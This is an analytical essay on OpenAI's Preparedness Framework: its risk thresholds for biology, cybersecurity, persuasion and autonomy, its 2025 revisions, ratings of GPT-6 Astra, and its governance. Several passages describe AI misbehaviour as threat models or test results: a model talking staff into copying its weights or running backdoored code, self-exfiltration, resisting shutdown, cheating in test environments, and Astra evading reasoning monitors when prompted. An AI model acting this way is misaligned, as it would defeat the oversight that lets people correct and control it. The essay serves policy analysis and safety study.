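| Average gain in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

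GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, difficulty or time. Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it, although the earlier red teaming had found that GPT-4 could save hours of research. The gains in completeness may partly reflect style, because language models write long answers and people do not always write down every detail they find.

None of the gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of comparisons. OpenAI applied the correction because it had tested each measure, task and group separately, and when researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

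OpenAI also counted answers that scored at least eight out of ten, a level it considered more worrying. More people reached this level with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could have detected only very large effects, so its results are weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift". It pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a danger can do much more harm than raising a false alarm.

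The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the table does not establish that the model helped experts more. Students met refusals or errors more often and spent some time trying to get around the safeguards. In the framework's terms, the experts used something close to a pre-mitigation model, while the students used a post-mitigation one. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so they were not good stand-ins for people who had taken one introductory course.

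Other limits of the study probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it might have been. Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, with a model that could not browse the web or use other tools. But the tasks measured only access to information, and knowing what to do is much easier than doing it in a laboratory. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online and, because bioterrorism is still rare, suspected that laboratory access and practical expertise were the more important obstacles.

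The study covered only the known threats in the first column of the grid. The experts' results are relevant to the medium risk level and the students' results to the high level, but OpenAI did not assign a rating based on either. It wrote that it did not yet know how large a gain would be dangerous, which the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" had left undefined.

### Biology ratings since 2025

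In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high level for biology. OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As NTI's *Risky Business* explains, the rating meant OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

By then the definitions had changed. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept one combination from each of the two pairs thezvi had found too close:

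- High: The model gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- Critical: The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

This scale is cleaner but more permissive in two respects. A model that could help anyone at all create a known threat would have been rated critical in 2023 and is now rated only high. Helping an expert create a less dangerous novel threat is no longer enough by itself for a high rating.

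OpenAI now uses a stricter comparison, measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so that the standard does not loosen as older chatbots become widely available.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as high for biological and chemical threats. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passed the threshold on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On one set of virology problems it scored about 56 percent, while human virologists averaged 22 percent. The four current tests for the critical level involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave, and the model did not reach the threshold on any of them.

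These tests err in the opposite direction from the 2024 study. When Astra refuses a question, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer because the model may have known the answer. This raised Astra's score on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how from 63 to 90 percent, above a threshold of 80. OpenAI considers the high rating precautionary and accepts that further laboratory studies might change it.

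Gunn's complaint also applies less to the newer work. For three of the four critical tests, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts about where to set the threshold, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra independently. But OpenAI still calls those thresholds preliminary and difficult to set.

### The removal of nuclear and radiological threats

Of the CBRN threats, the 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories, which have no high or critical threshold. It reasoned that basic facts about nuclear weapons are public, but the knowledge needed to build a working one is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI could not fully study the danger without access to classified information.

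OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure the relevant ability, and the nuclear risk seems to have failed mainly on that condition. The company did not claim that the possible harm was small. It promised to keep training its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, to prioritize nuclear research over radiological research, and to consult US national security officials about how to assess both risks.

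The change is defensible, because a rating that nobody could test properly outside a classified setting would have meant little. But it also means that no particular finding about nuclear weapons would automatically stop a release. If the danger grows, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the government.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two definitions of critical

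Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated critical in any category. OpenAI gave it that rating for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the high level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In February, about seven months earlier, OpenAI had deployed the first model it treated as high for cybersecurity. This supports thezvi's view that the high and critical levels were close together, at least in cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI's models were still below critical more than a year after reaching high.

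OpenAI used the 2025 definition, which differs from the original in one of its two alternative conditions.

| Route to critical | Beta framework, 2023 | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits of all severity levels, without human help | Across all software projects | In many hardened real-world critical systems |
| Novel attacks from a goal alone | Against hardened targets | Unchanged |

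A model can meet the new wording more easily, so the strictest rules apply sooner, much as thezvi had asked. OpenAI did not fully update the accompanying explanation, which still refers to exploits "for all software". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates from 2023, and the condition about attacks a model carries out when given only a goal is one of the parts that remain unchanged.

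The best evidence for the rating comes from tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

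Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but its training data probably included some of the answers. In one task, it failed with the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two zero-days during the test.

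Astra clearly did not meet the condition about all software in the 2023 definition of critical. On OpenAI's test of software similar to what it uses internally, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but they fall far short of covering every software project.

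The condition about novel attacks is harder to judge because OpenAI did not specify how many hardened targets a model must be able to attack. thezvi read it as all of them, in which case Astra fails this condition too. If one or two are enough, the browser test comes close to meeting it, since Astra started with little more than an objective and devised its own way in. But breaking one chosen program in a laboratory is narrower than planning and carrying out an attack on an organisation that is defending itself. Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on Irregular's longer simulated attacks and 52 percent on its tests of avoiding detection.

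OpenAI could therefore have defended either a high or a critical risk level under the original definition. The choice might not have changed its precautions much, because the beta framework's rules also applied to a model that OpenAI expected to reach critical.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals, and added monitors that can stop a task if the model appears to exceed its instructions. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to try.

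The safeguards also depend on who is using the model. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to demonstrate an exploit with the standard protections, and 92 percent for organisations in Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. Under the beta framework, OpenAI would have had to show that both versions were at medium risk or below. For Daybreak Blue, it could have done so only by counting the restriction to trusted users as a mitigation.

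## The risk levels for persuasion and model autonomy

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it kept cybersecurity and most of CBRN as tracked categories. It dropped persuasion and divided model autonomy into three parts.

### Persuasion at almost no cost

OpenAI used "persuasion" to mean the risk that content from a model convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. The content might be fixed, like an article, or interactive, like a conversation. People persuade one another all the time, so OpenAI rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could make cheap and widely available. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes so much work, such as talking to voters one at a time or making a polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasion up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

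| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
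| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model rated medium, so it was in effect willing to make the cheap workforce available. It expected that workforce to be useful for get-out-the-vote campaigns, but also for biased journalism, ordinary scams and targeted phishing.

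OpenAI included deception and social engineering in the persuasion category, so its sample tests went well beyond politics. Some tested ordinary influence by measuring whether people came to believe a political claim after reading the model's articles or after a long series of conversations with a digital "friend", and whether the model could get them to donate to charity or install a browser extension. Others tested deception by measuring whether the model could trick employees into giving up their passwords, get a biology laboratory to approve a subtly dangerous proposal, or persuade OpenAI's own staff to run code with a hidden backdoor or copy the model's weights to a new location. The last test is also relevant to model autonomy, because a model that can talk an employee into copying its weights can escape without hacking.

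### The objection that the levels were too vague

In his December 2023 review, thezvi called most of the persuasion section "far too vague". OpenAI had not defined "country-wide change agent", which he took to mean people and groups who succeed in persuading others on a large scale. He wanted OpenAI to specify how many people a model had to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He thought a good set of tests would then allow the continuous score he preferred.

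He also listed methods of persuasion that a test of generic written content would miss. A model could tailor its argument to one person, use voice and images, or try to persuade someone over a long period. It could also use blackmail, seduction, bribery or faked popular support. The digital-friend test at least covers repeated contact. He suggested adding tests with plainly harmless goals, such as persuading people to keep a gratitude journal. A model would have no reason to refuse these, so they would show its real ability.

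The persuasion scale is also inconsistent in what it measures. OpenAI compared the model's content with ordinary human content at the low and medium levels, compared it with a type of person at high, and described its effect on the audience at critical. Persuasion experiments usually measure how far opinions move, but OpenAI did not give a figure for that at any level.

The vagueness mattered because OpenAI's chief executive expected persuasion to become a problem early. In late October 2023, around the time the company announced its Preparedness team, Altman posted that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post quoted by Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

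### The levels applied to two studies from 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political subject.

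| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could earn cash bonuses. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even after this coaching, they trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

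The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. This fits OpenAI's idea of persuasion as a commodity, since the model could supply arguments almost for free.

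These results are clearly above low, and the AI easily beat the randomly chosen person in OpenAI's definition of medium. That alone does not make the rating high, since OpenAI's sample scorecard gives a medium rating before mitigations to a model that is significantly more persuasive than human-written articles and more persuasive than a human friend.

The better argument for a high rating is that the AI beat professional persuaders when money was involved. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The model rated medium in OpenAI's sample scorecard did no better than people at raising donations.

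Two points count against a high rating. The study's debaters and canvassers are not obviously country-wide change agents, and it included no one who clearly was. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The evidence falls far short of a critical rating. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, which is impressive but far from "almost anyone", and giving away part of a £1 bonus is not a serious sacrifice.

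The other study was closer to everyday chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

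Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. (The 21 points are not comparable with Hackenburg's figures, which come from a 0–100 scale.)

By itself, the covert result would support a low rating, because a forgettable article might have about as small an effect. The open conversation would support at least a medium rating, so the rating would depend on which test OpenAI chose. Its digital-friend test is similar in length to the covert condition, but OpenAI wanted to compare the model with a human friend, and this experiment had no human persuaders. A person who slipped arguments into eight weeks of conversation might have had just as little effect.

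Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli looked for persuasion outside experiments and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending, yet Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 percent replied.

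The election results are imprecise evidence, because many other things influence voters and an advertisement is not a conversation. The reply rate is more informative, because AI did best in text conversations in the experiments, and nearly everyone the campaign contacted declined to have one.

OpenAI could reasonably have rated some of these models high based on how persuasive their content was, but medium would fit better based on its reason for the high level, which was that such a model could dramatically affect elections. Under the beta framework, the choice between the two ratings would have decided whether OpenAI needed further mitigations before release. The definitions do not settle which rating is correct, so thezvi's complaint is sound.

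### The removal of persuasion in 2025

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. OpenAI also did not keep persuasion as a research category, although about 70 percent of the entrants to its challenge had stressed it.

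The definition of severe harm probably counted against persuasion. OpenAI now defined such harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and someone could swing an election without causing either.

OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its other policies. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigated influence operations. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for identifying where content comes from.

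Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release and would rely on usage rules and monitoring afterwards. They also reported several objections. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies downgrade a risk just as their systems get close to it.

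An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, found the decision reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made the most substantial case against removal. He had thought persuasion one of the best parts of the beta framework, partly because other developers' policies lacked it. The only technical ground he could find for excluding it was the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. But people might not want to undo the harm from a very persuasive model, he argued, because the model would have persuaded them not to. It could also convince them that it was not dangerously persuasive. He agreed that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with medium risks, but did not see how a response by society could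 cope with a model at the critical level.

The 2026 studies support both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure persuasion carefully, though they needed thousands of participants. But OpenAI's criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and the covert experiment suggests that success in a paid conversation is a poor predictor of political effects. For political persuasion at the levels seen so far, the removal is defensible. thezvi's argument is about much stronger models, and a small effect in 2026 offers little reassurance about those. A company that has stopped testing will also find it harder to notice when the effect grows.

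A ban on political campaigning doesn't address the danger of a model deceiving the people who oversee it. OpenAI's 2025 version still covers part of this danger under other names. Undermining safeguards, one of its new research categories, includes deception by the model. Another, long-range autonomy, includes social engineering where an attack requires it. Neither category has a high or critical threshold.

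### The four levels of model autonomy

The model autonomy scale runs from a model that does one thing at a time to one that people might be unable to stop.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server or completing a freelance job, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project |
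| High | Carry out new, open-ended machine learning tasks on a real company codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive and replicate in the outside world at a profit with minimal instruction, or exfiltrate itself past existing security, or do AI research with no human help |

OpenAI's example of high risk was a model that changes the company's own code to train a new model that is better at editing code. Its example of critical risk in AI research was a model that independently finds and confirms a way to halve the computation needed for a given result. By the usual formula for effective compute, that discovery is equivalent to doubling the hardware. Under the beta framework's retesting rule, OpenAI would have to evaluate its models again after little more than one such discovery.

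OpenAI sketched three tests in addition to those of buying servers and finding freelance work. The first would check whether the model could cheat in a structured environment by getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The second would give the model long research engineering jobs, such as fixing bugs that had made a model worse. The third would check whether the model could get through any important layer of the defences around its own weights.

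OpenAI grouped self-copying, escape and AI research by a model because these quite different activities all depend on autonomy. It expected a model that could survive on its own or escape to be able to make unified plans across many kinds of work, from running commands on a computer to organising freelance jobs. It also wanted a fairly short list of categories and acknowledged grouping some risks partly for efficiency.

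All three also result in people losing control. A model that has copied itself elsewhere might adapt to attempts to shut it down. A model that does AI research alone could set off what OpenAI called an intelligence explosion, which the beta framework defines as a runaway cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes more capable of further improvements. OpenAI warned that a concentrated burst of such gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

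The grouping left a gap in the middle of the scale. A model could reach high only through machine learning work, but it could reach critical in three ways, two of which were replication and escape. A model that steadily got better at surviving on its own but stayed mediocre at research would remain at medium, then move straight to critical. OpenAI could release it until then, unless the company's forecasts gave enough warning.

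### Was the high autonomy threshold too high?

thezvi considered autonomy probably the most important of the four categories and was more alarmed by its thresholds than by any others. He called each of the three critical conditions a five-alarm fire and wanted OpenAI to lower all of them substantially. If a model can escape under the security OpenAI already has, he pointed out, the company should worry that it already has escaped.

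The high threshold also seemed too late to him. A model at that level would be close to improving itself repeatedly, and he wanted OpenAI to halt both development and release at that point, at least until researchers knew much more about controlling such systems. Even a model that had just reached medium made him uncomfortable, and he thought GPT-4 was getting close to that level.

Akash reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in the post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*. Akash liked the framework's clarity and graded levels, but pointed out that OpenAI could apparently still make internal use of a model rated high. Keeping a model inside the company reduces most dangers, but it might not reduce the danger of accelerated AI research, because a model that is good at AI research can speed up AI the most when it works in OpenAI's own research codebase.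 Akash saw a substantial chance that such use would produce enough progress for an intelligence explosion, and therefore recommended that OpenAI lower the threshold or describe specific procedures to keep the process under control.

OpenAI's stated reason for drawing the line there was that a model at the high level would speed up research immediately but would not yet have shown that it could sustain the improvements, and would still need computing power. This is more convincing if hardware is the main limit on AI research, because then a model that writes excellent code cannot speed up research indefinitely. If the main limit is skilled engineers' time, the speed-up could be large well before a model works "fully autonomously", as the critical level requires. A model that did nine-tenths of the research and left the rest to people would not meet that condition.

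Akash also wanted OpenAI to keep its categories but add levels based on a model's general capabilities, like Anthropic's. With the categories alone, OpenAI might train a model to stop designing biological weapons and then consider it safe, even though the ability to design them would have shown dangerously strong general scientific reasoning. This is a serious concern for autonomy, because the skills that make a model dangerous in this category also make it useful as an engineer, and a developer is unlikely to want to remove them.

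### How OpenAI split autonomy in the 2025 version

OpenAI separated model autonomy into three capabilities in 2025 and tracked only one of them:

- AI self-improvement, the ability to accelerate AI research, became a tracked category.
- Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions that leads to severe harm without human direction, became a research category.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers surviving, copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, also became a research category.

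OpenAI explained that self-improvement needed different tests and carried a distinct danger, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in what AI can do. It thought it did not yet understand how long-range autonomy and replication might cause severe harm well enough to track them. If long-range autonomy develops further, OpenAI plans to require a report on protections against misalignment for any model that is also high or critical in a tracked category. If replication develops further, OpenAI plans to start tracking it.

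The new self-improvement thresholds are:

- High: The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.
- Critical: The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

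thezvi thought OpenAI had moved the critical threshold in the wrong direction. In 2023 a model that found a twofold efficiency gain by itself would have qualified, and now it had to be superhuman or transform the company's pace. He also showed how late the measure of speed would come. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. If the company waited three months to confirm that the pace was holding, about three generations would have passed, or more if each new model accelerated the next. He had heard that this condition was only a backstop, and OpenAI did label it a lagging indicator, with the superhuman scientist as the leading one. That makes the slow measure less of a problem, but it leaves the early warning at a very high level.

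He was also puzzled that OpenAI used 2024 as the baseline for high in self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI's models were already very close to that threshold in April 2025 when measured against 2021. OpenAI used 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical threats. By choosing 2024 for self-improvement, it left out any speed-up its researchers had already gained from AI by then.

thezvi also strongly disliked the demotion of autonomous replication. He read the results of RepliBench, a newly released test of that ability, as showing that models were close to having it. OpenAI held that the danger needed more study. He replied that it was hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail, especially when the opponent might be a capable and autonomous model.

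Self-exfiltration no longer has its own threshold, though thezvi thought cybersecurity still covered it. Under the beta framework, OpenAI would have had to assess whether the models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could also have exfiltrated their own weights. If they could, they would have been critical for autonomy, whatever their cybersecurity rating.

OpenAI's first critical rating in any category was Astra's for cybersecurity in September 2026, so it had not rated any model critical for self-improvement before then. As thezvi pointed out, a high rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security, so OpenAI could sell access to a model that speeds up AI research as long as nobody could steal its weights. He doubted that the company would sell anything close to a superhuman researcher, but only because it would not want its competitors to have one.

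## The Safety Advisory Group and the board's power to reverse decisions

The beta framework's rules on release and further development depended on a model's risk level, so OpenAI needed a process for determining that level. It created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of its own staff, to review the Preparedness team's evidence and recommend what to do. The leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) would then decide, and the board could reverse that decision.

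### From monthly report to final decision

OpenAI set out the ordinary process as follows:

1. The Preparedness team sends a monthly report to SAG, the leadership and the board. It covers the scorecard, forecasts, possible new risks and any protective action the team suggests.
2. SAG assesses the merits of each case it receives.
3. SAG's Chair forwards the case to the leadership, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team. The Chair adds a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them.
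4. The leadership makes the final decision and oversees any mitigations, with SAG's help if it wants it.
5. The board can review the decision. Where necessary, it may reverse the decision, order a different course of action, or both.

OpenAI's examples of next steps include speeding up security work and approving a change to the scorecard. The second example suggests that the leadership makes the final decision on a model's risk level. If the chief executive did not accept a high risk rating for a model, the rule against releasing it would not apply.

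The Preparedness Framework is not quite consistent about whose agreement is needed before the safety baselines apply. It makes the Preparedness team responsible for updating the scorecard, and in one example scenario the baselines seem to apply as soon as SAG's Chair accepts the evidence. In the other, they apply once the chief executive has agreed too. The second reading fits better with the rest of the framework, in which the leadership is the default decision-maker "on all decisions".

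The board's copy of the monthly report is probably the best protection in this process. The directors would hear about bad test results from the people who ran the tests, and OpenAI promised to give them documents without being asked. In its announcement of the framework, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI described a slightly different route, in which SAG would review all reports and send them to the leadership and the board at the same time. Either way, the chief executive would not control what the directors saw. But SAG's Chair, the leadership or the board could change how often the report came out, so a chief executive who disliked them could ask for fewer reports.

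OpenAI's leadership did not have to wait for the board before acting. Under the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice, so a willing board could respond within days. By then a new model might already be on sale. OpenAI could withdraw it, but that would not undo any harm people had already done with it.

If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask SAG to fast-track its report, and SAG's Chair would arrange any immediate response with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI set no deadline for this process and did not provide for an automatic pause while SAG deliberated.

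### Who sits on SAG

OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members and Chair after consulting the board. Membership rotates every year, though the leadership can reappoint people for continuity. The Chair makes any final decisions SAG needs to make, so SAG could send the chief executive a recommendation that most of its members disagree with. OpenAI did not name the members or say how many there would be.

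Madry said in his December 2023 talk that SAG would represent the whole company, with people from product and research as well as from Superalignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness. Product staff know how a mitigation would affect a product and may be more willing to carry out a plan they helped write. But some of the people judging whether a model is safe to launch would also have been working to launch it. A member who kept opposing the chief executive could lose the seat at the next rotation without being dismissed.

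OpenAI told the Safety Advisory Group to recommend mitigations that were "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety". It described pausing deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary.

The leadership could also make decisions without SAG. OpenAI added this "for the avoidance of doubt", explaining that SAG could not "filibuster", or hold up a decision by prolonging the discussion. The clause goes further than preventing delay requires, because it would let a chief executive skip SAG even when SAG was ready to advise promptly, and OpenAI did not require the chief executive to explain why. The board could at least find out, since the company promised to document its decisions and show them to the directors and, with some redactions, to staff.

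| Party | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Test models, report to the board, request the fast track | Cannot stop or pause anything |
| SAG | Judge the evidence, recommend action, call for safety drills | Cannot block a decision or insist on taking part in it |
| Leadership | Make every decision, appoint SAG | The board can overrule it |
| Board | Demand reports, reverse decisions, order another course | Has to be informed, and willing to act in time |

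Some early coverage overstated the safety staff's power. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) attributed the blocking power to the team, although the article correctly attributed it to the board. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) was accurate in both its headline and its text. Neither mentioned in these passages that, under OpenAI's wording, the board could also reverse a decision to hold a model back.

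### Audits, drills and amendments

OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations and the corresponding mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. Reviewing the methods takes less work but is a weaker check, because an auditor could approve a good test that OpenAI's staff had carried out badly. SAG would set how often audits took place, and the leadership or the board could ask for more.

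SAG would also call for safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency. OpenAI wanted the drills to test how well the company would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". Developers rarely admitted in a safety policy that their commercial interests might distort their response to a danger. Akash liked the idea of drills and recommended in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations* that OpenAI hold one every month, or at least begin with five a year.

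Decisions about audits and drills followed the standard process, in which the SAG Chair made a recommendation, the leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The chief executive could therefore refuse an audit of the evidence behind their own decision, unless the board overruled the refusal.

Changes to the framework went through the same process. Any team could propose one by supplying new wording and the evidence for and against it. This made the framework easy to improve, which was sensible for a beta whose thresholds OpenAI called speculative. But it also meant the chief executive could release a model that SAG considered high risk either by rejecting SAG's assessment or by accepting it and approving a higher threshold. OpenAI did not set a waiting period for amendments or promise to publish them before they took effect.

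### A forecast of critical risk within six months

The second of OpenAI's two example scenarios applies the whole process to an urgent case. Because of a new prompting technique, the Preparedness team forecasts critical cybersecurity risk within six months, when the next model finishes training.

| Who acts | What happens in the scenario | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Reports the forecast and requests the fast track | The team finds the technique too late, or never |
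| SAG | Agrees with the evidence | Members want firmer proof and use up the time |
| Chief executive | Also agrees, so training stops until mitigations are ready | The chief executive rejects the forecast, and training continues |
| SAG and other teams | Draw up mitigations and stronger security | The plan deals only with the technique that the team found |
| Chief executive | Approves the plan | Approval comes with less money or staff than the plan needs |
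| Board | Does not overrule | The directors do not understand the evidence or hesitate to act |
| Preparedness team | Tests monthly and finds that mitigations keep the risk at high | The tests miss what a determined attacker could do |
| Outside auditor | Confirms the result before development resumes | OpenAI cannot find a qualified auditor |

Everyone in the scenario agrees at every stage, so it doesn't show how the process handles a dispute. People would be most likely to disagree about the forecast, because at that point no model has the dangerous ability and the evidence is an extrapolation from a recently discovered technique. A chief executive could in good faith find that evidence unconvincing and let the training run continue. SAG could not prevent this, and the Preparedness team could only appeal to the board through its reports. If the chief executive wanted to wait for stronger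 evidence, each month of waiting would use up one of the six months available for building protections.

OpenAI did not say whether development would have to wait if it could not find a qualified auditor for the final step. This was a realistic problem in late 2023, since Madry himself described third-party auditing of AI as a nascent field.

OpenAI faced a similar situation with Astra in August 2026 but had much less time, at least judging by its public statements. It paused some work on the model when it issued its first public warning, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) adds that the finding triggered safety protocols. The critical rating came 25 days after the warning. OpenAI may have had private forecasts before August, but a process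 built around monthly reports would have produced only one between the warning and the rating.

### The argument for more vetoes

thezvi was pleased that OpenAI had given its board an explicit power to overrule the chief executive, because the directors now had an option short of firing him. In theory, he pointed out, if one person decides and another can overrule, the second is really the one deciding. He was less sure about practice. He asked how OpenAI would keep the directors fully informed, whether they would feel able to use the power, and how they could defer to the company's experts without deferring too much.

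His main objection was that OpenAI treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt in the same way. He wanted the Preparedness team, SAG, the leadership and the board to each have to approve any potentially risky release, or any development past a checkpoint. The leadership would still make ordinary decisions, and people could disagree with those without vetoing them. He also wanted each of the four to have a "big red button" to stop everything immediately in an emergency, until people had time to think.

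thezvi argued that such a system would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The engineers could advise against launching but had no veto, and the people making the decision were under political pressure. The comparison suits SAG's position well. Still, a veto would have saved the shuttle only if the engineers had been willing to use it under that same pressure.

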